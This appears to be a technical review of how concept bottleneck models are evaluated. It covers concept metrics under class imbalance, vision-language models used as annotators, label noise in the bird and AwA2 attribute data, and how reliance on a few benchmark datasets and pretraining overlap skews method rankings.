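Suppose that 50 of 1,000 bird photographs are labeled "yellow crown". This is the share for an attribute found in ten of the 200 species, the minimum Koh's filter allows. One model predicts "absent" for every photograph. Another detects 40 of the 50 yellow crowns but wrongly predicts one in 60 other photographs.

| Model | TP | FP | FN | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 | AUC |
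|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "absent" | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Imperfect detector | 40 | 60 | 10 | 93.0% | 86.8% | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The model that never looks at the photograph has the higher accuracy. The other three measures all favour the detector.

*Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the labels in Koh's version of the bird data are positive, which again gives a baseline of 80%.

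For AwA2, the baseline depends on how many 1s each animal's row contains and how many photographs each animal has:

baseline = 1 − (Σ n_c × s_c) / (Σ n_c),

where n_c is the number of photographs of animal c and s_c is the share of 1s in its row. The elephant's row has 25 ones among 85 values, so always answering "absent" is 71% accurate for elephants. If that row is typical, the 78.5% concept accuracy that Park and colleagues reported for AwA2 is only about eight points above the baseline.

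### Measures for rare concepts

Balanced accuracy gives the photographs with the concept as much weight as those without it, however few there are:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

F1 ignores true negatives, which are what make the always-absent model look good. It combines precision, the share of reported positives that are right, with recall, the share of labelled positives that the model finds:

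F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Some papers report macro F1, which averages the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent" and so takes true negatives into account. If 20% of the labels are positive, a model that always answers "absent" has a macro F1 of about 0.44, compared with an F1 of 0 for "present" alone.

The area under the ROC curve is the AUC that Penaloza and colleagues reported. Over all pairs of one photograph with the concept and one without it,

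AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / (all pairs).

If a model outputs only 0s and 1s, as in the table, this equals balanced accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether AUC is good enough for rare concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures by randomly deleting half of a concept's positive labels or adding false ones. A useful measure should change noticeably when the labels become this much worse. AUC failed the test, and only five measures passed, including F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall.

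In the yellow-crown example, deleting 25 of the 50 positive labels lowers a perfect detector's F1 from 1 to 0.67. Its AUC falls only to 0.99, because the 25 new "false positives" are a tiny part of the 975 photographs now labelled 0.

That sensitivity is a problem when annotators miss attributes. The detector in this example made no mistakes, so its F1 of 0.67 falls short of 1 only because of errors in the labels. By a rough estimate, workers labeling the SUN scenes missed almost half of the attributes present.

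### The concept alignment score

A yes/no concept prediction leaves out most of what a concept embedding model passes to its class predictor. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that several kinds of bottleneck model had similar concept accuracy, and proposed the concept alignment score to compare the models' representations.

To compute it for "yellow crown", a program takes the model's numbers for that concept in every test photograph and groups similar photographs into clusters. It then measures how far the clusters separate the labels:

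h = 1 − H(C | Π) / H(C),

where H(C) is the entropy of the concept labels and H(C | Π) is the entropy that remains once the cluster is known. The program repeats this with different numbers of clusters and averages the results over all concepts.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 photographs have yellow crowns, so H(C) is 0.72 bits. One cluster contains 25 photographs, 18 of them with yellow crowns, and the other contains 75, two of them with yellow crowns. The remaining entropy is 0.35 bits, so h = 1 − 0.35/0.72 = 0.52. If the clusters separated the labels perfectly, h would be 1.

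However, a model can score highly on the bird data without representing crowns. All photographs of a species have the same voted label, so clusters that each contain one species separate the labels perfectly for every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues noticed that their model's numbers for "white wings" placed birds of the same species close together. They interpreted this as the model capturing meaningful structure, but a species recogniser would produce the same pattern.

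### Concepts written by a language model

Since 2023, many developers have stopped using human attribute labels for training. They ask a language model for phrases that would help to identify each class, then use a vision-language model to score how well each phrase fits each photograph. CLIP, the usual choice, converts the photograph and the phrase into lists of numbers, u and v, and compares their directions:

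score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖).

The human labels are then used only to check the result. This check requires an attribute that matches each phrase, and often there is none. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) list phrases from published bird models, including "a loud, harsh cry", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". No bird attribute matches these, and no photograph could confirm the cry. The vocabularies are also much larger than Koh's 112 attributes, with one model using 370 phrases, another 723 and a third at least 2,000.

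Debole and colleagues avoided the problem by rewriting each of the dataset's attribute names as a short phrase and making every model use the same list of phrases. For example, "has_wing_color::white" became "white wing". Each phrase then has exactly one human label to compare with.

Even so, the vision-language model may not link the words to the same visual features as the annotators did. The bird list includes "all-purpose beak", "eyebrow head" and "perching-like", which are options from an identification form. A worker choosing "all-purpose" could compare it with the other beak shapes on the form, but CLIP receives only the phrase. Fixing the list also means that these models were tested with a vocabulary their developers did not choose, and most of them recognised birds less accurately than in their original papers.

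### Vision-language models as annotators

Debole and colleagues used three datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-drawn objects labeled with 42 concepts, such as "red wall" and "small object", and the task is to detect a red pill shape. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labeled with 39 concepts, such as "eyeglasses", and the task is to predict gender. The third is the bird data with Koh's 112 attributes.

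They first compared the labels from three vision-language models with the human or computer-generated labels. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a phrase and draws boxes around them, and LLaVA answers questions about images. The table gives average precision and recall.

| Annotator | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
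| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

CLIP produces scores rather than yes/no answers, so the researchers used some of the reference labels to fit a cut-off for each concept. They did not use these labels to adjust the other two.

LLaVA could have achieved its impressive bird results without relying on the photographs. The question it was given, printed in an earlier version of the article by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), begins by naming the image's class. LLaVA could therefore answer from prior knowledge of the species, and such answers would score well against the voted labels. Grounding DINO's 90% recall is also surprisingly high. The original workers often disagreed with a voted label of 1, so an annotator that judged only what each photograph shows would probably do so more often than Grounding DINO did.

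The researchers then trained bottleneck models on these labels or scores. The table shows their bird results, with two further measures from *Concepts Worth Having*, a later paper by some of the same researchers.

| Model | Source of concept values | Species F1 | Concept "AUC" (article) | Concept AUC (later paper) | Concept macro F1 (later paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
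| VLG-CBM | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA-trained bottleneck | LLaVA | 0.66 | 0.43 | – | – |
| Label-free bottleneck | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| LaBo | CLIP | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

The label-free model recognised species almost as well as the model trained on human labels, but its concept predictions were barely better than always predicting "absent", which would give a macro F1 of about 0.44. Accurate species predictions are therefore not evidence that a model's concept predictions are accurate.

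The article's "AUC" values seem too low. An AUC of 0.25 would mean that a model usually ranks photographs without the attribute above those with it, yet the later paper gives LaBo 0.66. The lower figures would make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, where random scoring gives roughly the share of positives, which is 0.20 for the birds. The order of the models is similar either way, but the article's figures can't safely be compared with AUCs from other papers.

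### Concept accuracy and concept quality

Debole and colleagues also measured three aspects of concept quality, including disentanglement and impurity. Disentanglement is high when each predicted concept is informative about only one labelled concept. To measure it, they trained a classifier to predict each labelled concept from all the predicted ones and checked which predictions it relied on. Impurity compares how the predicted concepts relate to the labels with how the labels relate to each other, so that a model is not penalised for correlations in the dataset, such as bald men often having beards.

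For leakage, they sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They trained one classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the first ℓ labelled ones, and compared their F1 scores for the class:

leakage = [1 / (k × Z)] × Σ max(F1_predicted(ℓ) − F1_labelled(ℓ), 0).

The sum runs from ℓ = 1 to k, the number of concepts, and Z scales the maximum to 1. A positive difference means the predicted values contain class information that the labels lack.

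The article's abstract states that concept accuracy and quality are not strongly correlated, but its analysis of 75 trained models supports this only for leakage. On CelebA, for example, the LLaVA-trained model had the best concept AUC of the four models without human labels, at 0.51, but also the most leakage, at 0.99. Concept AUC did have a strong rank correlation with disentanglement (0.86) and impurity (−0.76, where lower impurity is better), so models with more accurate concepts usually scored better on both.

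On the birds, every model's leakage was 0.10 or less, but we can infer little about the models from this because a complete row of voted labels already identifies the species. Once the classifier has enough labelled concepts, predicted values add almost nothing. Debole and colleagues also warn that a model with poor class predictions will tend to score low on leakage whatever its concepts contain.

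*Concepts Worth Having* tests a compromise in which people label a few photographs and a Gaussian process, a statistical model, extends their labels to similar ones. With 340 labelled bird photographs, 7% of the training set, the better version reached a concept macro F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on all the labels. But the method judges similarity using a general-purpose image network. If that network groups birds by species, the method will get the right answers by copying a species' row of labels, without examining the wings.

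### A few labels per class

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported large gains from a similar idea in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. They added a small trainable layer that corrects CLIP's concept scores. They trained the layer to match human labels on a few photographs per class, and to make concept scores similar within a class and different between classes.

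| Dataset | Labelled photographs per class | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, corrected | Gain | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (312 attributes) | 9 | 24.43% | 63.53% | 39.10 | 75.84% → 81.45% |
| AwA2 (85 attributes) | 10 | 49.02% | 81.13% | 32.11 | 90.14% → 93.20% |

The study does not give its formula for concept accuracy, and its bird figures are hard to reconcile with the usual formula. Workers mostly selected only one or two of about a dozen options, so roughly nine in ten labels are 0. A model that always predicted "absent" would therefore be about 90% accurate by the usual formula, far above even the corrected model. The study's measure probably counts mainly the attributes labelled present. If so, its figures are not comparable with the 96.6% that Koh's models reached.

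Selvaraj and colleagues treated the datasets' own attribute labels as ground truth. In AwA2, all photographs of an animal have the same attribute labels, so one labelled photograph of each animal would have revealed the whole class-attribute table, including every label in the test set. Their description of ten photographs per class as 1.4% of the available concept labels is therefore misleading. Training the model to give similar scores to all photographs of a class also pushes it towards these class-level labels and away from differences between photographs, such as a hidden tail.

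### When the model and the label disagree

The study's published examples suggest that such disagreements can come from the model's errors or from labels that describe things an image cannot show. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, CLIP's highest-scoring attributes wrongly included "hooves", "tusks" and "horns". After the correction, the top attributes included "bipedal" and "long leg", but also "smelly", "fast" and "jungle". These predictions agree with the table, although a photograph cannot show that an animal is smelly.

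On one view, disagreement between a model's predictions and the human labels shows that the model is wrong. Selvaraj and colleagues found that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all its parts, so a red breast also produces high scores for a red wing and even a red eye. The vision-language models also did badly on Shapes3d, where careless annotators can't explain the results because the program that drew the images also recorded their labels. Some of the errors there may come from the wording of the concepts, which include "slightly big object" and separate colours called "lime" and "green".

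The other view is that the old label is wrong, or at least wrong about this photograph. Debole and colleagues call the human labels "expert annotations", but the bird labels are Mechanical Turk workers' answers after Koh's majority vote, which gave every bird of a species the same labels. A vision-language model that correctly describes an unusual-looking bird therefore loses credit.

The most direct way to separate model errors from label errors is to have several people re-examine photographs on which the model and the label disagree. They should not know the species or either answer, and they need a "not visible" option.

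| Label | Model | What reviewers see | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow crown: 1 | 0 | A yellow crown | The model missed it |
| Yellow crown: 1 | 0 | No crown, because a leaf covers it | The label describes the species |
| Yellow crown: 0 | 1 | A yellow crown | A worker missed it or the vote removed it |
| Yellow crown: 0 | 1 | A black crown and a yellow breast | The model spread the main colour |
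| Buff belly: 1 | 0 | Half say buff, half say brown | The word is ambiguous |

Reviewers should also check some photographs on which the model and the label agree, since both can be wrong in the same way.

Researchers need tests such as Bader's edited birds to learn how the model reached a correct answer, because new labels cannot show this. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifiers trained to detect a concept inside a network often achieve high accuracy by relying on spurious correlations. It recommends additional measures, including how well the evidence for a concept overlaps with the right region of the image.

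Koh's independent model has a concept error of 3.4%, so it disagrees with about 22,000 of the 649,000 labels in the bird test set. Reviewing a random sample of 500 disagreements would be enough to estimate the share that are label mistakes to within about four percentage points. At the original workers' speed of 7.6 seconds per question, three reviewers could each check all 500 in just over an hour.

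## How the choice of datasets shaped which methods were tested

Researchers who propose a new concept bottleneck model usually test it on the Caltech birds dataset. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, counted the datasets used in 123 papers on these models published since 2020. The birds dataset appears in 72, and no other appears in more than 22. A method that suits bird photographs will therefore look good in much of the literature, whether or not it works elsewhere.

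### What the papers tested on

The table lists the ten most common datasets in that count. A paper that uses several datasets counts towards each of them.

| Dataset | Content | Examples | Concepts | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech birds | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 |
| AwA2 | Animals | 37,322 | 85 | 22 |
| CelebA | Celebrities' faces | 202,599 | 40 | 21 |
| SkinCon | Skin conditions | 3,230 | 48 | 15 |
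| Derm7pt | Possible melanomas | 2,022 | 7 | 10 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 14 | 7 |
| OAI | Knee X-rays | 36,369 | 10 | 6 |
| PH2 | Possible melanomas | 200 | 7 | 4 |
| CEBaB | Restaurant reviews (text) | 15,089 | 4 | 4 |
| DTD | Textures | 5,640 | 47 | 4 |

aPascal/aYahoo and the SUN Attribute Database are missing, so neither can have appeared in more than four of the 123 papers. Panousis and Marcos, who used SUN alongside the birds, are among the few exceptions.

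*What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, includes two papers from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% of the papers use only images.

Methods that get their concepts from a language model don't need attribute labels, so they tend to be tested on somewhat different datasets. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review that compares such methods, reports results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures of common objects and animals), ImageNet, the scene dataset Places365, and the bird dataset, which is the only one of these with attribute labels.

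The counts do not show which methods were tested on which datasets, so some individual papers are described here. Several change the bottleneck itself. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) selects which concepts a person should check, and *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) adds training objectives. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) predicts the class with logical rules, while *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) represents relations between concepts. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds sets of models with similar accuracy.

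Other designs let some information bypass the named concepts. The models in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) also pass up to 64 unnamed values to the class predictor. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) examines how much this extra channel reduces interpretability.

A third group explains networks that are already trained. TCAV (2018) finds a direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to a concept and measures how much the prediction depends on it. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) compares TCAV with a newer method, U-ACE. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies post-hoc bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to a trained network. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations*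 (2025) adjusts explanations to their readers' preferences.

| Method | Tested in | Attribute datasets | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Koh and colleagues (2020) | Birds | Knee X-rays |
| Concept embedding | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2022) | Birds | CelebA, artificial data |
| Interactive bottleneck | *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* | Birds | Chest X-rays |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* | None | CelebA, artificial data |
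| coop-CBM | *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* | Birds, AwA2 | CelebA, tumour images |
| Concept-residual models | *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* | Birds | CIFAR-100, knee X-rays |
| TCAV and U-ACE | *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* | Birds | ADE20K (scenes) |
| Corrected CLIP scores | Selvaraj and colleagues (2024) | Birds, AwA2 | RIVAL, white blood cells |
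| Post-hoc bottleneck | *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* | Birds | None |
| Adaptive explanations | *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* | Birds | ImageNet, chest X-rays |
| Graph bottleneck | *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* | Birds, AwA2 | Flowers, skin images, CIFAR, chest X-rays |
| Side-channel models | *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* | None | CelebA, sums of handwritten digits |
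| Rashomon slice | *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* | Birds, AwA2 | CIFAR-10, faces |
| Label-free bottleneck | Debole and colleagues (2026) | Birds | Shapes3d, CelebA |
| Probabilistic and energy-based bottlenecks | Skirzyński and colleagues (2026) | None | Artificial robots, Sudoku boards |

Twelve of the 15 papers used the birds and four used AwA2. None used SUN or aPascal/aYahoo.

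### Why the birds and not the scenes

Saralajew and colleagues attribute the bird dataset's popularity to its combination of species labels, attributes and part locations. Large datasets with concept labels were also scarce. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) complain that this shortage forces researchers to use either the bird dataset or Broden. Broden combines four older datasets, including ADE20K and Pascal, and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures.

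After Koh's group used the bird dataset, later researchers had good reason to use it too, since they could compare their results with published ones. They often also copied how the group had prepared the labels. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* repeats Koh's example of crows with black wings when it explains the majority vote. AwA2 is also convenient, because a single small table supplies all its concept labels.

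Nobody seems to have explained why the other two datasets fared so badly, but their design suggests some reasons. SUN has only 20 photographs for each of its 717 categories, which is very few for training an ordinary classifier. It also leaves out objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues show an explanation of the prediction "bedroom" in which "bed" contributes most, but SUN has no "bed" attribute. Researchers who wanted to explain scenes could find labelled objects in Broden.

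aYahoo has a more basic problem. Its 12 classes do not occur in aPascal, so a bottleneck model trained on aPascal has never learned to predict them. That suited the dataset's original purpose, but it rules out the usual test of class accuracy. This leaves the 20 aPascal classes. Even the true attributes do not always tell these classes apart, as the voted attributes do for the birds, so a bottleneck model would probably compare poorly with an ordinary network.

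### The argument for a skewed picture

One can argue from this pattern that the datasets influenced which methods now seem to work. The argument has three premises:

1. Most methods share the same few tests.
2. Those tests have the same unusual traits: one object in the middle of the picture, a fixed list of concepts, concepts that almost determine the class, and little variation within a class.
3. Methods that suit these traits score better on the shared tests than they would on other data.

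If all three are true, some of the field's apparent progress is progress on birds.

### How much the tests overlap

An obvious objection to the first premise is that 51 of the 123 papers did not use the bird dataset. Most of the other 72 also used at least one other dataset, as the table of methods shows.

But the additional datasets vary from paper to paper. If we pick two of the 123 papers at random, the chance that both used the bird dataset is (72 × 71) / (123 × 122), or 34%. The chance is 3% each for AwA2 and CelebA. If two methods from different papers can be compared on a shared dataset at all, it will usually be the bird dataset.

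Even then, the two papers may have used different labels. The coop-CBM paper kept all 312 attributes, partly because of concerns about the fairness of dropping some. The concept-residual paper tested with and without the majority vote. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* used Koh's 112 attributes in one setting and a list of 370 concepts in another. It also says that all images of a class share the same concepts in AwA2, while the bird concepts belong to individual images. This is true of the original bird release, but Koh's processing gives all images of a class the same concepts. The first premise therefore holds more for the photographs than for the concept labels.

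### Traits that the tests share

Images in the bird, AwA2, CelebA and CIFAR datasets mostly show one subject each, which makes the concepts easier to interpret. If a photograph shows a black bird and a white one, a single score for "black wing" does not show which bird has the black wing. A method that tracks objects separately has little advantage when each image contains only one. Scene datasets such as ADE20K do contain multiple objects per image, and a few researchers have used them, mainly to explain networks after training.

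All these datasets also come with a fixed list of concepts, and Koh's list for the birds has 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 Mechanical Turk workers to use concept-based explanations of different lengths. With eight concepts, participants recognised 72% of those present in a picture and took about 17 seconds. With 32 concepts, they recognised 57% and took 46 seconds. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32. Experiments on the birds rarely penalise a method for requiring many more concepts than this, because a simulated user can correct all 112 instantly.

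Whether the concepts almost determine the class depends on the dataset. The concept-residual paper treats the concept sets as complete for the knee X-rays and the birds with voted labels, but incomplete for CIFAR-100 and the birds with unvoted labels. The side-channel paper considers CelebA's concepts insufficient for its task. This is a real objection to the second premise, since CelebA is almost as popular as AwA2.

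However, researchers often had to invent the class to be predicted, which can bring the trait back. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* turned the chest X-rays into a bottleneck test by using "No Finding" as the class and the other 13 observations as concepts. An X-ray has no finding more or less by definition when the other observations are absent, so the class is easy to predict from the concepts. The paper also converted "uncertain" observations to 0, much as careless users of the bird data do with hidden parts. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* built both its concepts and its classes from the eight most evenly balanced facial attributes in CelebA.

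The last trait, little variation within a class, is the clearest case, since the voted bird labels and AwA2's table both give every image in a class the same concept labels. In medical datasets, concepts can differ between images of the same class. These datasets therefore provide the best evidence on whether a method can handle such differences, but each appears in far fewer papers than the bird dataset.

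Medical image datasets have labelling problems too. Skirzyński and colleagues list subjective concepts as a problem for all three skin datasets and for the chest X-rays, and noisy labels for SkinCon and the chest X-rays. The main advantage of medical images is that correcting their concepts has a practical use. A doctor may want to know whether a mole would still look dangerous without its streaks, whereas Skirzyński and colleagues see no clear practical purpose in correcting the concepts of birds, AwA2 animals or celebrities' faces.

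### Rankings that changed on other data

The third premise needs evidence that methods rank differently on different datasets. There are several examples, though not all point in the direction one might expect.

Koh's original paper compares bottleneck models with a standard network on bird images and knee X-rays. On the birds, the standard network made fewer errors than any of the bottleneck models. On the knee X-rays, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did better, with a typical error of 0.418 grades compared with 0.441 for the standard network. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly when they assign the grade, so a model that predicts these concepts can readily derive the grade from them. In this comparison, bottleneck models did worse against the standard network on the birds than on the X-rays, which counts against any simple claim that the popular bird benchmark favors them.

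Selvaraj and colleagues got the opposite result with their corrected CLIP scores. Their concept model was more accurate than an ordinary image network on the birds (81.5% to 79.2%). The ordinary network was more accurate on AwA2 (94.0% to 93.2%), on RIVAL, a dataset with 18 visual attributes (99.5% to 98.5%), and at predicting the attributes of white blood cells (66.1% to 64.2%). These gaps are small, but a reader who saw only the bird results would conclude that the concept model was the more accurate of the two.

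Artificial data can separate methods that score similarly on the bird dataset. In the XOR test used by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, the label is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can reproduce this rule, so a model with a single linear layer after its concepts should fail unless it also passes other information to that layer. Two of the five kinds of model they compared scored about 51%, no better than guessing, while the other three scored 99%. On the bird dataset, the same two scored 67% and 73%, and the other three scored between 71% and 77%. One model that failed XOR therefore scored higher on the birds than one that solved it, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

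Researchers who design a test along with a method can also choose a test that the method will pass. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* states that one of its artificial datasets was designed to show the advantage of concept embeddings. Such a test can show that other models have a weakness, but not how often that weakness matters in practice.

In the same 2022 study, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that a network trained without any concept labels had a higher concept alignment score than two kinds of bottleneck model on the birds, but a lower score than the bottleneck models on CelebA. Their explanation is that CelebA's concepts are evenly balanced across its classes by design, while grouping the bird photographs by species is enough for a high score.

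Skirzyński and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison. They drew thousands of simple robots and assigned each to one of two types by a known rule based on features such as head shape, antennae and whether the feet are pointy. They then trained four kinds of bottleneck model on the same images with different concept lists. The first list came from the rule itself. The second was one that annotators might write after seeing a sample of robots, with six specific foot shapes in place of "pointy". The third was the second list with labels supplied by CLIP.

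The table gives accuracy after perfect corrections, with no limit on the number of concepts corrected. An ordinary network reached 88%. For the CLIP labels, the first row refers to a label-free bottleneck.

| Model | Concepts from the rule | Annotators' list | Annotators' list, CLIP labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 92.0% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| Concept embedding | 89.2% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
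| Probabilistic bottleneck | 90.2% | 86.1% | 73.8% |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 91.0% | 84.3% | 72.9% |

With the right concepts, the ordinary bottleneck ranks first and the concept embedding model ranks last; with CLIP's labels, they swap places. Much of the difficulty with the annotators' list comes from robots whose foot shape did not occur in training. All six foot concepts are 0 for these robots, so a person has no foot concept to correct, just as Koh's list has no "red wing" to switch on. With every listed concept corrected, the ordinary bottleneck classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

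Voted bird labels resemble the first column in that the full list of concepts is enough to identify the class. That would favour the ordinary bottleneck in intervention tests. The comparison is limited, though, because the robots are much simpler than photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmark for diagnosing models rather than ranking them.

### Explanations that changed with the dataset

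Methods such as TCAV need a set of images with concept labels, called a probe dataset, to produce an explanation, so the choice of dataset affects the explanation as well as the score. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network twice, using ADE20K and then Pascal as the probe dataset.

A simple method based on correlations explained the prediction "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when it used ADE20K, and by "plaything" and "road" when it used Pascal. NetDissect labels individual units of a network with the concepts that activate them. Of the 123 units it labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels, such as "pool table" from one and "horse" from the other. The directions TCAV found for the same concept in the two datasets were nearly unrelated, with an average similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical.

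The network was the same throughout, so these differences came from the images and labels used to examine it. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of those from ADE20K. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Using the bird images to explain a network trained on general photographs goes against this advice, though few alternatives exist.

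The researchers also found that concepts were harder to learn than classes. Median average precision, adjusted for how common each label is, was 2.3% for bird concepts and 65.9% for bird species. This casts some doubt on explanations in which the model recognises the beak first and then the species. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the concepts, because the researchers predicted them with a linear classifier on top of a general-purpose network, while the class results came from the model being explained.

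### What the argument establishes

Together, these cases support the claim that the ranking of methods on the bird dataset is a poor guide to their ranking on other datasets, which is a modest version of the third premise. Saralajew and colleagues similarly warn against reading much into small differences in accuracy on the bird dataset.

We cannot conclude that the datasets determined which methods researchers invented. Label-free models, for instance, became popular because vision-language models appeared and concept labels were expensive. Their developers could then move to ImageNet. We also cannot observe which methods researchers abandoned after a bad result on the bird dataset.

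CUB's popularity also made concept models easier to critique. Because many models had been trained on the same bird photographs, critics could test several at once, and they could use the labeled part locations to systematically hide a wing or a beak. Much of the evidence that concept models rely on the wrong part of the image comes from CUB and from SUB, a set of synthetic bird images, each with one attribute changed. Researchers might have taken longer to notice this problem if they had spread their tests over 20 datasets.

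### Animals and photographs seen before the test

Tests on both popular attribute datasets can also be easier than they look, because developers rarely train an image network from scratch. They adapt one already trained on a large collection, usually ImageNet, which may include the test animals or photographs.

For AwA2, the overlap is in the classes. ISTA warns that some of its 50 animals are also among the ImageNet classes used to train the standard feature-extracting network. This undermines tests of zero-shot recognition, where the test animals are supposed to be new. If the network has already learned from hundreds of labelled leopard images to tell leopards from other animals, its features will separate leopards from everything else, and the zero-shot method only has to attach the right description to an existing group.

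In 2017, Xian and colleagues proposed a split that avoids this by testing only on animals absent from the network's training classes. The table shows how the split affected six of the 13 methods that ISTA lists for AwA2, and gives each method's rank among the 13.

| Method | Original split | Corrected split | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.7% | 54.1% | 1 | 8 |
| ALE | 80.3% | 62.5% | 2 | 2 |
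| GFZSL | 79.3% | 63.8% | 3 | 1 |
| CONSE | 67.9% | 44.5% | 9 | 11 |
| SSE | 67.5% | 61.0% | 10 | 4 |
| Direct attribute prediction | 58.7% | 46.1% | 12 | 10 |

All 13 methods lost accuracy on the corrected split, by 16 percentage points on average. SAE fell from first place on the original split to eighth. Direct attribute prediction, the oldest approach, overtook two newer methods. The corrected split tests different animals, and some of the loss may be because they are harder to recognise. Even so, the original scores were a poor guide for choosing a method.

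Researchers normally train concept bottleneck models on AwA2 with images of every animal class, so a class that also occurs in ImageNet does not violate the evaluation protocol. The overlap may still affect what the model learns. A network pretrained on ImageNet that already recognizes leopards can predict the leopard's attributes without learning to detect spots.

Caltech advises caution with any network pretrained on ImageNet or other images from Flickr, because the training data may include photographs from the bird test set. ImageNet's labels do not include attributes such as belly colour, so a network could not have memorised the attributes from them. But it could have learned what kind of bird a particular photograph shows, and with voted labels, this would make the attributes much easier to predict.

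This should matter less when researchers compare two methods built on the same pretrained network, because both get the same help. It matters more when they compare a model built on CLIP with one built on an ImageNet network. CLIP learned from a far larger collection of images and captions, and a caption on a Flickr photograph may well name the species. AwA2's photographs also came partly from Flickr, and the corrected split considers only ImageNet's classes, so it does not rule out that CLIP saw the test species named in captions.
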